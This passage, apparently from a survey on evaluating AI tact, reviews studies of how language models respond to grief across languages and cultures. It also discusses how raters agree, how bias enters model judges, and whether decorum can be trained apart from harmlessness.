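Almajed and ALdayel (2025), in *Incongruent Positivity*, looked at tone. They collected 745 posts from the discussion site Reddit, of which 379 came from forums on grief and stress and 366 from forums where people ask for advice, mostly about relationships. For each post they took the highest-ranked human reply and generated another with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model. Trained raters then marked three kinds of misplaced positivity:

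- **Dismissive** replies imply that the person is overreacting.
- **Minimising** replies play the problem down or offer generic advice, such as drinking more water.
- **Unrealistic** replies promise that everything will work out.

On the grief and stress posts, raters found 15.4% of the model's replies dismissive and 33.0% minimising, compared with 7.0% and 26.8% of the human replies. Unrealistic promises were rare in both. On the advice posts, raters found 56.8% of the human replies minimising, compared with 19.4% of the model's. Raters thought the model's reply gave more emotional relief in 65.8% of the advice cases, but they chose the human reply in about half of the grief and stress cases.

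Some of the published percentages contradict one another. The study reports that 76.1% of human replies to grief and stress contained no misplaced positivity, which leaves 23.9% for all three kinds together, less than the 26.8% it gives for minimising alone. The model's figures for the same posts total 69%, although every reply should have had at least one label. The comparison was also uneven, because Reddit users had voted for the best human reply, while the model's reply was not picked from several. The study is decent evidence that a small model can belittle grief, but a poor basis for estimating how often it does, particularly as it doesn't separate grief from exam stress.

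The researchers then trained two somewhat larger open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, on replies to people in distress. They trained one version of each on replies with strong or moderate emotion and the other on replies with hardly any. On the grief and stress posts, 53.4% of the replies from the version of Llama trained on emotional replies were minimising, while 54.2% of the replies from the other version were free of misplaced positivity. Training on more emotional replies seems to have taught the model to reassure people, and minimising often takes the form of reassurance. However, a classifier assigned these labels, and it was not very accurate, with an F1 score of 0.52 on replies that people had labelled.

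### Remembering a grandparent in six languages

A reply can avoid all these faults and still not fit any particular culture's customs. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts in English, French, German, Italian, Romanian and Spanish, three times each. One prompt asked for meaningful ways to honour an elderly relative who had died. Baluta, a professional language assessor who works in all six languages, judged the replies herself.

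Most Romanians belong to the Orthodox Church, whose well-known customs for remembering the dead include holding a memorial service called a *parastas*, giving away food as *pomană*, and making *coliva*, a sweet dish of boiled wheat. None of the replies mentioned any of these customs, and the German replies named no German memorial institutions. Baluta says the Romanian text reads like a competent translation of an English template.

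The Romanian and German replies differed in structure. The Romanian replies began with what to do immediately after the death, such as telling neighbours and former colleagues, and put the dead person's faith first when discussing the ceremony. The German replies began with preserving personal memories and mentioned religion halfway down a list. Baluta connects this with a more communal attitude to death in Romania and a more private one in Germany.

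Baluta may be reading too much into the replies, since there were three per language for this prompt and no second rater. Baluta also treats the German replies' closing offer of further help as typically German, though chatbots end replies that way in many languages.

The missing customs are better evidence, because anyone can check whether a word appears. The model can probably produce local material, since it did so on other prompts. When asked about supporting someone in distress, its German replies gave the number of a German crisis line. Its Romanian description of a rainy city compared umbrellas to mushrooms after rain, which Baluta recognised as a Romanian folk image. The model may have left out *coliva* because the prompt never said that the family was Orthodox, but it could have mentioned the custom with "if your family is Orthodox". A tester could check this explanation by adding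 a sentence about the relative's church and seeing whether the customs appear.

### Support in wartime Ukrainian

The Romanian in Baluta's study was fluent, but *SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026) found that models can also lose fluency and warmth when they change language. The benchmark has 500 prompts, each in English and Ukrainian, from people dealing with stress, panic, loneliness, tension or displacement within their own country. Bereavement isn't one of the categories, even though the prompts concern people living through a war.

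Three models answered every prompt in both languages. A native Ukrainian speaker with excellent English then scored 300 of the 3,000 replies from 1 to 5 for empathetic accuracy (recognising what the person feels without resorting to clichés), linguistic naturalness (flow and idiom), and contextual and cultural grounding (taking the person's background into account). A reply that scores 3 is fluent and relevant but vague, and one that scores 2 is generic and slightly robotic.

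| Model | Empathetic accuracy, English then Ukrainian | Naturalness, English then Ukrainian | Grounding, English then Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.14, then 3.56 | 3.44, then 3.44 | 3.54, then 3.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.44, then 2.72 | 3.56, then 2.70 | 3.70, then 2.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.70, then 2.58 | 3.92, then 2.16 | 3.26, then 2.16 |

Llama had the best score for empathy in English and the worst in Ukrainian, where it tended to sound academic and to translate English clichés word for word. A tester who ranked the models on English condolences could therefore choose the wrong one for a Ukrainian-speaking family. DeepSeek did about as well or better in Ukrainian than in English, so the drop isn't inevitable.

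Each score is the average of one person's ratings of about 50 replies, and ratings from a panel of three model judges did not show the same decline. GPT-4o also wrote the prompts, and Chorna had a native speaker check only 75 of them. If some of the Ukrainian prompts were stilted, the models' replies may have been stilted as a result.

### Keeping a polite distance

Even in English, models have a recognisable way of being polite. Linguists distinguish positive politeness, which builds rapport through compliments or interest in the other person, from negative politeness, which avoids imposing on them through hedges, apologies and indirect wording. A condolence letter may use both, as in "He taught half this street to swim" (positive) and "please don't feel you have to reply" (negative).

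In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) asked 156 people and three models to give feedback on something another person had done, such as playing the piano or giving a presentation. Each scenario stated how good the speaker really thought it was, from no hearts to three, and in most cases whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both. When the performance was good, both people and models praised more, but the models kept hedging while people hedged less.

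Zhao and Hawkins point out that a listener may take a hedge as a hidden criticism. Someone who reads "your analysis seems reasonably sound" may start looking for the mistake. Hedging could be worse in a condolence, where "he seems to have been a good father" would raise a doubt the writer never intended. But mourners often welcome hedges about what the writer asks of them. The Japanese woman who wanted no contact for a year after her mother's death would probably have preferred a letter that asked nothing of her. A tester would need to mark what each hedge is about, because a simple count would treat both kinds alike.

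Despite the hedging, another 156 people who compared the replies in pairs preferred the model's 66% of the time. However, these raters were not the recipients of the replies, and the human writers were paid participants with no friendship at stake. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which now have successors.

### Faux pas and white lies

A neighbour who asks a widow how her husband is, not knowing that he has died, has committed a faux pas. To see why the question hurts, a model has to track what each of them knows. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an early comparison in which GPT-4 matched or beat people on most tests of reasoning about other minds, but was much worse than them at recognising a faux pas.

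Understanding a white lie takes the same kind of reasoning, because the liar knows something the other person doesn't and wants to spare them. *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 100 English conversations that each include a white lie. Some characters know the truth and others hear only the lie, often because they were out of the room when the truth came up. The models had to say whether a statement was true, why the character said it, and which characters knew enough to recognise the lie.

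People scored above 85% on every type of question. No model both spotted the lie and gave the kind motive behind it in even half of the cases. Models had particular trouble giving the motive without options to choose from. A DeepSeek model picked the right motive from a list 75% of the time, but wrote it correctly only 26% to 36% of the time, depending on the scoring method.

One of the five groups of lies is meant to soothe someone's feelings and includes the kind of softened explanations of death that adults give children. The models did very well on this group. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models recognised familiar phrases, much as they recognised that Santa Claus isn't real, without working out who knew what. Recognising a familiar phrase would be enough to understand a father who says that Grandma has gone to sleep, but perhaps not a lie that a family has made up for the occasion,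 such as that the uncle who killed himself had a heart attack.

The human scores come from 12 people who answered 15 of the 100 sets of questions. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the gap may have closed since then. The test covers only understanding, and a model could understand the father's lie and still correct him in front of his daughter. Liu and colleagues do not recommend that models tell white lies themselves.

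### Customs the mourner never mentions

People rarely tell a chatbot what customs they follow, but they may reveal them indirectly. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to such hints. It used 60 invented people from six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese), each of whom follows some of their culture's norms and rejects others. A model received 18 earlier conversations in which the person revealed these preferences without naming the culture, perhaps by mentioning that an elder would have to decide. It then had to answer 52 health questions in a way that suited that person.

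GPT-5.2 accommodated only 6.5% of the norms that people followed, but its replies were right for 51.7% of the norms that they rejected. It was already right for 47.3% of the rejected norms when it saw no earlier conversations, so most of its apparent success came from giving everyone much the same advice, which happens to suit people who reject the norms. Even when the researchers explicitly listed each person's norms, GPT-5.2 accommodated 22.2% of those the person followed, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accommodated 26.7%.

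The scoring probably makes models look worse than they are. GPT-5.2 wrote a checklist with an item for every norm that a character followed or rejected, then marked the replies against it. When the character was Chinese, the checklist averaged nearly 16 items. Most patients would find it odd if a doctor worked eight customs into an answer about a rash. The questions are about health, not mourning, although the Chinese norms include a reluctance to allow autopsies. In a mourning version, a woman could mention in passing that her mother-in-law makes the decisions about mourning, and a week later ask for help with a death notice. A good reply might suggest showing the draft to her mother-in-law.

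That suggestion would help the woman follow a norm among people. Other norms apply to the chatbot itself, and *Cultural Compass* separates the two. Its examples include a Canadian norm against raising money, relationships or politics uninvited, which applies to both a guest and a chatbot. The Jewish rule that a visitor waits for the mourner to speak applies only among people, because a chatbot speaks only after someone writes to it. The expectation in Jigawa that nobody asks what killed a child might well apply to both people and chatbots, since a chatbot could break it by advising a visitor to ask or by asking the mother itself.

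As a demonstration of how a tester could use the distinction, Cheng and her co-authors had models answer prompts based on the etiquette norms in *NormAd*, and had a model judge look for breaches. When the prompt didn't name the country, the judge found that Gemini 2 Flash broke norms among people in 22% of cases and norms for the chatbot in 23%. The figures were 15% and 11% for GPT-4o, and 4% and 5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Naming the country reduced Gemini's breaches of norms among people to 16% but increased Claude's to 7%. The researchers did not check the judge's decisions with human experts. *NormAd* has no category for death, so these rates are weak evidence of how models treat mourners.

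### Two replies to Irina

The criteria from these studies are easier to compare on a single message. Suppose Irina writes to a chatbot: "My grandmother died on Sunday. My aunts are making the coliva tomorrow. I keep thinking that I never called her back." She asks no question and doesn't mention her religion, but the coliva, a wheat dish, strongly hints at it. A poor reply might go like this.

| Sentence | Criterion |
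|---|---|
| "I'm sorry for your loss; she is in a better place now." | Breaks empathetic accuracy. It is a cliché, and Irina hasn't said what she believes. |
| "Everyone forgets to return a call sometimes." | Minimising. |
| "You mustn't dwell on it." | Dismissive. |
| "Try writing in a journal, going for walks and drinking plenty of water." | Breaks advice restraint. |
| "Soon you'll have only happy memories of her." | Unrealistic. |
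| "You could also plant a tree in her honour." | Breaks cultural grounding, since her family is already honouring her in its own way. |

A better reply is shorter and uses what she wrote.

| Sentence | Criterion |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry about your grandmother." | Meets naturalness. People who think a machine should not offer condolences would cut it. |
| "It sounds as if that call is what hurts most right now." | Meets empathetic accuracy. It neither excuses her nor blames her. |
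| "Your aunts may have stories about her while you make the coliva together." | Meets cultural grounding. A strict rater might count it as advice. |
| "What did the two of you usually talk about?" | Positive politeness, because it shows interest in her grandmother. |
| "There's no need to answer if you'd rather not." | Negative politeness, which suits a question she may not want. |

The third sentence shows how the criteria can conflict. Full marks for advice restraint would require leaving it out, which would remove the reply's only acknowledgement of the coliva. The sentence also implies that Irina will be in the kitchen, although she said only that her aunts would be.

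The better reply suits only this message. If Irina had asked how much wheat to boil for forty guests, she would have needed a recipe, and asking about her phone calls would have been tactless.

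## Whether raters agree on what is tactful

One rater might give the reply to Irina a higher mark for mentioning the coliva, while another might lower the mark because she hadn't asked for advice. If these two raters would also rank two chatbots in opposite orders, a tester who used only one of them would learn which chatbot that rater prefers, but not which is more tactful. Disagreement between raters limits what a tester can conclude from a score, and how much depends on why they disagree.

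### Error, ambiguity and real difference

Suppose ten raters score the condolence "She is with God now" from -2 (very unfitting) to +2 (very fitting). Five give it +2 and five give it -2.

Some raters may have made a mistake, such as reading the scale backwards. A tester can check by showing them the same item a week later, since people are less likely to repeat a slip than a rating they believe in. Random slips cancel out over enough raters.

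Raters may disagree because the item is ambiguous. If it doesn't mention the mourner's beliefs, half the raters may have pictured a churchgoer and half an atheist. Adding a sentence about the mourner might help, but hiring more raters won't. Ambiguity caused many of the disagreements between the two annotators in the study by Jurgens and colleagues.

The raters may also hold different norms. Even if the item describes the mourner as a churchgoer, some will mark the sentence down because they think a condolence shouldn't mention God unless the mourner has done so first. Rewording the item won't settle that disagreement, and a larger panel would only measure it more precisely. If the tester picks one side for the answer key, the benchmark measures how well models follow that side's norm.

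### Krippendorff's alpha

People who mark at random will sometimes agree, so a bare percentage of matching marks can mislead. Researchers use statistics that allow for chance. One of the most common is Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of raters:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ, the observed disagreement, is the average squared difference between the marks that different raters gave the same item. *D*ₑ, the expected disagreement, is the average squared difference between any two marks in the set, regardless of item. (For labels without an order, such as "safe" and "unsafe", the difference is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't.) Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, about 0 when their marks for the same item differ as much as marks drawn at random, and negative when they differ more.

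Here two chaplains mark four replies to a widow.

| Reply | First chaplain | Second chaplain | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | -2 | -2 | 0 |
| D | -1 | 1 | 4 |

*D*ₒ is the average of the last column, 1.25. *D*ₑ is the average squared difference across all 28 possible pairs of the eight marks, 6.25. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.25/6.25 = 0.8. Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha above this level.

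Now suppose the chaplains give four fairly good replies marks of 2 and 2, 1 and 2, 1 and 1, and 0 and 2. They differ by as much as before, so *D*ₒ is still 1.25. But the marks now lie close together, so *D*ₑ is only about 1.11 and alpha falls to -0.13. A tester can therefore raise a benchmark's alpha by adding a few appalling replies, even if the raters agree no better about the replies that good models write.

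### Experts, crowdworkers and models as judges

No study in this field reports alpha for a large set of condolences. The closest evidence comes from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), which used 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, all of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the supporters' replies on 21 criteria, as did crowdworkers and three models.

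The researchers mostly used weighted kappa, a measure related to alpha that compares two sets of ratings. Again, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The table gives the results for 50 of the conversations, all about problems at work, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model.

| To what extent did the supporter... | Experts with one another (median pair) | Experts and crowdworkers | Experts and model |
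|---|---|---|---|
| shift the focus to themselves? | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| give unsolicited advice? | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| show understanding by paraphrasing? | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| validate the person's emotions? | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

Experts agreed most about behaviour visible in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less when they had to guess what the supporter meant or how the other person felt. Two raters should therefore agree more easily on whether the reply to Irina contains advice than on whether it shows understanding.

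Even the high agreement figures cover only part of tact, because raters can agree that a reply gives advice and still disagree about whether it should have. The criterion closest to decorum was whether replies seemed appropriate to the conversation and on topic. The experts' median agreement on it was 0.49, and the model's agreement with them was 0.23.

Across all 21 criteria, the model's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, slightly above the experts' 0.58 with one another. This comparison slightly favors the model, because Kumar and colleagues compared its ratings with the median of three expert ratings, which varies less than a single expert's rating. The model's instructions also included three conversations that experts had scored.

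The crowdworkers' median agreement with the experts was 0.33, and their average ratings were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 criteria. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts found this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, but the other three thought it validated emotions, encouraged the person to say more or demonstrated understanding.

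The experts may be wrong about what helps. For six criteria, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies they received. Their median agreement was 0.33 with crowdworkers and 0.11 with experts. Kumar and colleagues caution that both the crowdworkers and the people seeking support may simply have rated generously. But if a widow feels comforted by a reply that an expert rates poorly, a benchmark built on the expert's ratings measures how well models follow a theory of comforting.

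### Judging one's own country

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) studies disagreement. Its framework, PACT, describes situations in which a local norm conflicts with a personal preference, such as when a host expects guests to take off their shoes but a guest would rather keep them on. The researchers showed 63 such scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States and collected 4,098 judgements. Participants chose between the norm and the preference, both for what they would do themselves and for what would be socially appropriate.

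People agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues link this to research showing that people notice more variety within their own group than in others. If mourning works the same way, a panel of Americans might agree quite well about what a family in Jigawa expects because none of them knows enough to disagree. The tester should then treat high agreement as a warning sign and ask people in Jigawa.

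Agreement was measured as the share of people who chose the more popular option. This share can't fall below half, and it tends to be higher in small groups, since three people can't split more evenly than two to one. So the comparison is fair only if the groups were similar in size. The scenarios also come from general collections of customs, such as dining and visiting, so they don't show how much people disagree about death.

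Six models answered the same questions. When asked what people would do themselves, Qwen often picked the majority's answer, but it was among the worst at matching the share of people who gave that answer. The models' answers didn't reliably vary more on the scenarios that divided people. The highest correlation between the variation in a model's answers and the variation in people's was 0.24.

### Common sense is less common than it looks

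People disagree even about statements that seem obvious, though etiquette might be unusually contentious. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used judgements of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people, with about 23 people judging each one. Each person said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most others would. Twelve of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it.

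The researchers scored each statement by how close people came to unanimity and how well they predicted the majority view. When they randomly split the participants in half, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60. With about 11 people per statement in each half, some of the shortfall is sampling noise. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the rest includes real differences in belief, and that giving every benchmark item one correct label hides them. They cite audits of common-sense benchmarks in which people who relabelled the items disagreed with up to a quarter of the official answers.

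*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* found that people agreed more about facts than opinions, and more about the physical world than about social life. Judgements of tact are opinions about social life, so a tester should expect people to disagree about them more than about most judgements. The paper also compared people's scores with those of 35 models, most of them now old. The best model's scores correlated with people's at 0.43. Many models' scores clustered near 0% and 100%, while people's were more spread out. The paper suggests that training on human approval is a likely cause, because it pushes a model towards a single well-rewarded answer.

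### Offence by country

Ratings of offensive language can depend heavily on where the raters live. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), average offensiveness ratings were above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina but below 0.6 in China. Differences between regions remained after the researchers allowed for age, gender and social class. *D3CODE* (2024) found that people disagreed most about items that named particular social groups, and the same may be true of condolences that mention a religion.

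A majority vote can hide such a split. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed eight sets of safety and offence ratings. They sorted raters' countries into four groups by whether people there hold more traditional or more secular values, and whether they value survival or self-expression more. In most of the datasets they could analyse this way, roughly 10% of items were probably unsafe according to exactly one group.

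One such item was an angry remark about how long the Catholic Church would take to "wise up". None of the eight raters from one group found it offensive, but all five from another did. If a tester pooled the 13 votes, the remark would pass by eight to five.

The 10% is a rough figure, since some groups had only three raters for an item, and a stricter threshold reduces it to about 3%. Adding culture to the statistical model reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only about 5% on average, so most of the variation must be among people from similar countries. This matches what Mayland and colleagues heard from bereaved people in England, whose wishes often differed from those of others in their own community.

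Agreement also varies by place. In *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), local raters in six Asian countries judged models' replies to questions paired with pictures. One question, "Should I gift this?", came with a picture of a clock, a present Chinese speakers avoid because the phrase for giving one sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. Alpha was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore but about 0.35 to 0.65 in Taiwan, Pakistan and India. In Korea it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones, but different people rated the two sets, so language may not be the reason.

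### Three ways to score a split

Scoring a model against the mean rating can hide disagreement among raters. The ten raters who split over "She is with God now" have a mean rating of 0, so a model that predicts 0 matches the mean exactly, even though it is two points away from every individual rating.

Scoring by majority gives no answer, because the vote is tied. If one rater changed from -2 to +2, the answer key would become +2. A model that predicted +2 would then get full marks, even though four of the ten raters thought the sentence very unfitting.

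The tester can instead ask the model to predict how all ten people will mark the sentence, and compare the predicted distribution with the real one. One measure is the earth mover's distance, the average number of points the predicted marks have to move to match the real ones. If the model predicts a mark of 0 for all ten people, five marks have to move up by two points and five down by two, so the distance is 2.

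| Model's prediction for the ten raters | Error in the mean | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ten at +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Seven at +2, three at -2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Five at +2, five at -2 | 0 | 0 |

Predicting the same mark for all ten raters gives a distance of 2, whatever the mark. A model can get a smaller distance only by predicting that raters will differ. Rubrics can have the same fault as the model that predicts 0. *Consoling the Bereaved* describes a scheme for grading sympathy cards that puts religious statements in the middle, below expressions of care and above advice, a placement that would suit neither half of the panel.

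Predicting how raters will split tests a model's knowledge, but its reply to a mourner must either mention God or not. The distribution of ratings can also help a tester compare replies. Suppose eight raters give a consolation that mentions God +2 and two give it -2, while all ten give +1 to "I'm so sorry. What was she like?" The consolation has the higher mean, 1.2 against 1. A tester who thinks two strong objections in ten are too many should prefer the question, and can explain why by publishing the individual marks as well as the means.

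### Who should do the rating

Different panels can rate the same sentence differently. Bereaved parents in Ontario disliked hearing "It was God's will". Yet *Parents', Families', Communities' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences of Care Following Neonatal Death*, a review of research in poorer countries, found that religious beliefs generally comforted parents. One Muslim mother in Malaysia said her family and friends always reminded her to be patient and take the loss as a test from God.

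Bereaved people seem well suited to judge whether a reply would help, but they differ from one another. In *Support needs, support use and perceived helpfulness of support*, people with signs of prolonged grief complained about unhelpful support more often than other respondents in two of the surveys. Complaints were less frequent overall by the last survey. A panel recruited soon after a death could therefore judge replies more harshly than one recruited later, and the work could also upset its members.

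The general public may judge the broad points of tact well enough. Lehman, Ellard and Wortman, in *Social Support for the Bereaved*, asked 94 bereaved people what had helped. They most often named contact with someone in a similar position and chances to express their feelings, and most often complained of advice and encouragement to recover. The researchers then asked 100 other people what they would say or do for a bereaved person, and most of their suggestions were of the kinds the bereaved had found helpful. Mourners nonetheless hear many unhelpful remarks, perhaps because people know what to say but lose their nerve when they face someone bereaved. If so, they could still be good raters.

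Raters of decorum should belong to the community whose expectations the item describes, which is often smaller than a country. The Singapore panels for *Pluralis* consisted of Malay and Tamil raters and left out the Chinese majority, for whom giving a clock is taboo. The panels' alpha was very high, but we can't infer from it what Chinese Singaporeans would think.

Clergy and funeral directors have seen far more mourning than most people and can catch errors in a written rule. A rabbi, for example, is a good judge of whether visitors should wait for Miriam to speak. But clergy and funeral directors meet families in a formal role and may report an official custom that families have quietly dropped. They could check the rule in an item, people from Miriam's community could judge what visitors now expect of one another, and bereaved members of that community could judge whether the reply would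 help.

### When the judge shares the model's habits

The worst fault of a model judge may be favoring prose like its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges ranked it, by an average of 1.22 positions.

Some of this apparent favouritism may be error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. The fair comparison is between how often it does this and how often it chooses an equally poor answer by another model.

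Model judges also favour answers from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models, and no judge saw its own answers. They compared how different judges rated the same family's answers, so that good answers would not be mistaken for favoured ones. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the others. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word. Adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. If the same happens with condolences, a judge could reward a stock phrase because it would have written the same one.

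The judges also changed their verdict in 55% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A tester can handle this by running both orders and counting reversals as ties.

Adding more judges doesn't remove a bias they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour moved towards that model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. A chatbot that describes itself as compassionate might therefore get higher marks for compassion from model judges than from people.

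Model judges can also miss violations that local people notice. Parrish and colleagues found that their panel of model judges missed 61% to 68% of the violations that human raters had identified in systems that committed few of them. Gemini's agreement with the experts was especially low on dismissiveness, at 0.17, so a judge like that might not flag "You mustn't dwell on it." Results about advice are more reliable, because Gemini agreed with the experts about advice almost as well as they agreed with one another. This lends some support to the finding by Huang and colleagues that leading models give too much advice, even though a single model judge did the scoring.

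A model might at least identify which items need human raters, but the one Saakyan and colleagues trained does not perform well enough for a tester to rely on. It separated contested items from items that every group considered safe with an F1 score of 0.72. Half the items were contested, so labelling every item contested would have scored about 0.67.

### Gross breaches and fine choices

Raters agree far more on some items than on others, so the evidence does not show that tact as a whole is too subjective to benchmark. Few raters would defend "Get over it", though they may disagree about "She is with God now". Bereaved people in Ontario and those bereaved during the pandemic complained of much the same things, including platitudes and unwanted advice.

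Testers can measure how far raters agree separately from how bad a reply is. *PluriHarms* (2026) had 100 people rate 150 prompts, and treated how harmful a prompt seems and how far people agree about it as separate scales. For mourning, a tester could show each draft reply to 30 people from the relevant community. If at least 27 call it unfitting, the item is strict, and any model that writes something equivalent fails. If the raters split, the tester asks the model to predict the split and scores how far the prediction is from the actual result. The cut-off of 27 is arbitrary, so the tester should fix it before seeing any model's results.

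Testers shouldn't do this sorting by instinct. The experts thought "we all wish things were different" was plainly dismissive, but most of the crowdworkers who rated it did not. Testers also need to look at each subgroup's ratings before pooling them, or they could mistake a reply that offends every Catholic on the panel for a matter of taste.

The sceptic can still object that the strict items, like questions about near-universal customs, will be too easy to separate leading models. Those models' replies would then differ only in the finer choices on which raters disagree, as the two chaplains did when they rated four fairly good replies (alpha of -0.13). The benchmark may have to report a tie between two models that both avoid gross breaches.

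## Whether decorum can be trained separately from harmlessness

A developer whose model ties with a rival on a test of tact will want to train the model further. If decorum is part of harmlessness, more of the usual safety training should help. If it is a separate target, it needs its own examples and score, and more safety training might make the model less tactful.

### A test of separation

Raters who judge how fitting and how hurtful the same replies are can show whether people keep the two apart. Training experiments can show whether a model can improve at one without the other. Three results together would make a good case that decorum is a separate target:

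- Training raises a model's decorum score while its harmlessness score stays put.
- Training raises a model's harmlessness score while its decorum score stays put or falls.
- Across many models, the two scores correlate only weakly.

Of these, the correlation takes the least work to measure, but it is easy to misread. Suppose decorum and harmlessness were the same thing, but noise made up half the variance in the decorum scores and a fifth of the variance in the harmlessness scores. The scores would then correlate at only √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63. A high correlation can also mislead, since more capable models may do better on both for unrelated reasons.

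Nobody seems to have tested this on replies to mourners. The closest study is *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, by Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026). They trained three small open models on 15,870 conversations between people and ChatGPT. For one version of each model, they rewrote all of ChatGPT's replies in a warm tone. For another, they matched the tone to the subject, so only some replies were warm. They then had GPT-4o judge the models' empathy on mental-health questions, and measured the share of safe replies to 700 risky prompts.

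| Model | Tone of the training replies | Change in empathy (five-point scale) | Change in safe replies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Always warm | +0.81 | -2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Matched to subject | -0.11 | +6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Always warm | +0.05 | -4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Matched to subject | -0.79 | -6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Always warm | +0.94 | -4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Matched to subject | -0.23 | +2 |

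In Llama, empathy and safety seem largely separable. Warm training raised empathy a lot and barely changed safety, while matching the tone to the subject improved safety and slightly lowered empathy. DeepSeek shows a similar but weaker pattern, and Qwen doesn't show it. With 700 prompts, a change of about three points in safety could be due to chance. Across all 18 versions of the three models that the study scored, empathy and safety correlate at about -0.2. Across just the three original models, the correlation is about 0.8, but three models are too few to establish much.

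Empathy is also a poor stand-in for decorum. Anna's list, with its rocket emoji, was warm.

### Training a model to find the norm

Developers can target norms more directly. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. A "generator" reads the situation and writes down the norms that apply. A second model, which the researchers leave unchanged, reads those norms and answers the user's question.

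The researchers built the generator's training data from 610 norms covering 124 countries and regions in PACT, the collection of conflicts between norms and preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote scenes around each norm. In some, nobody has acted yet, and in others, someone keeps or breaks the norm. Training on 1,290 such examples taught the generator to infer the norm behind a scene.

On 483 questions about local customs, the answering model mentioned a relevant norm 52.4% of the time without help and 76.8% of the time with a generator, a second, larger model trained to state the norms. Retraining the answering model itself raised the rate to only 58.8%. An untrained generator raised it to 72.7%, so most of the gain came from adding the generator rather than training it. Training the generator improved accuracy more, raising the average share of a reply's claims about norms that matched the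 reference from 43.4% to 53.2%. However, when two people marked a sample of 200 replies, an untrained generator that had seen three examples did slightly better than the trained one on both measures.

The scoring works better for a guest asking what to wear to a funeral than for a grieving widow, because a reply that makes no claim about norms gets zero. "I'm so sorry. What was she like?" would fail even if it broke no norm. Zhang and colleagues also scored norms but not harm, so they tested only half of whether the two can be separated. The answering model's safety training should survive because the model doesn't change, but a bad norm in the prompt could still lead it to give a harmful reply.

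Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) studied that risk in *The Culture Within*. Their benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries and is based on the Cultural Atlas, as *NormAd* is. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, which the host should put aside to open later. The researchers asked three models for advice and varied what the prompt stated. In one condition, the prompt named the country and stated a false norm, such as that people open gifts at once.

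| The prompt states | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country nor norm | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| The country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| The country and the true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| The country and a contradictory norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

Scores are the share of replies that two model judges found consistent with the documented norm. Stating a false norm in the prompt lowered scores by 32 to 47 points compared with naming the country alone. The models retained the knowledge, though. When the researchers stopped Llama from drawing on the words of the false norm while it answered, its score rose from 18% to 58%, about the same as when the prompt stated no norm.

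Arif and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on correct answers, including answers to prompts that stated false norms. The share of appropriate replies to such prompts rose to between 85% and 93%, even for countries left out of the training. The models did slightly worse when the stated norm was true.

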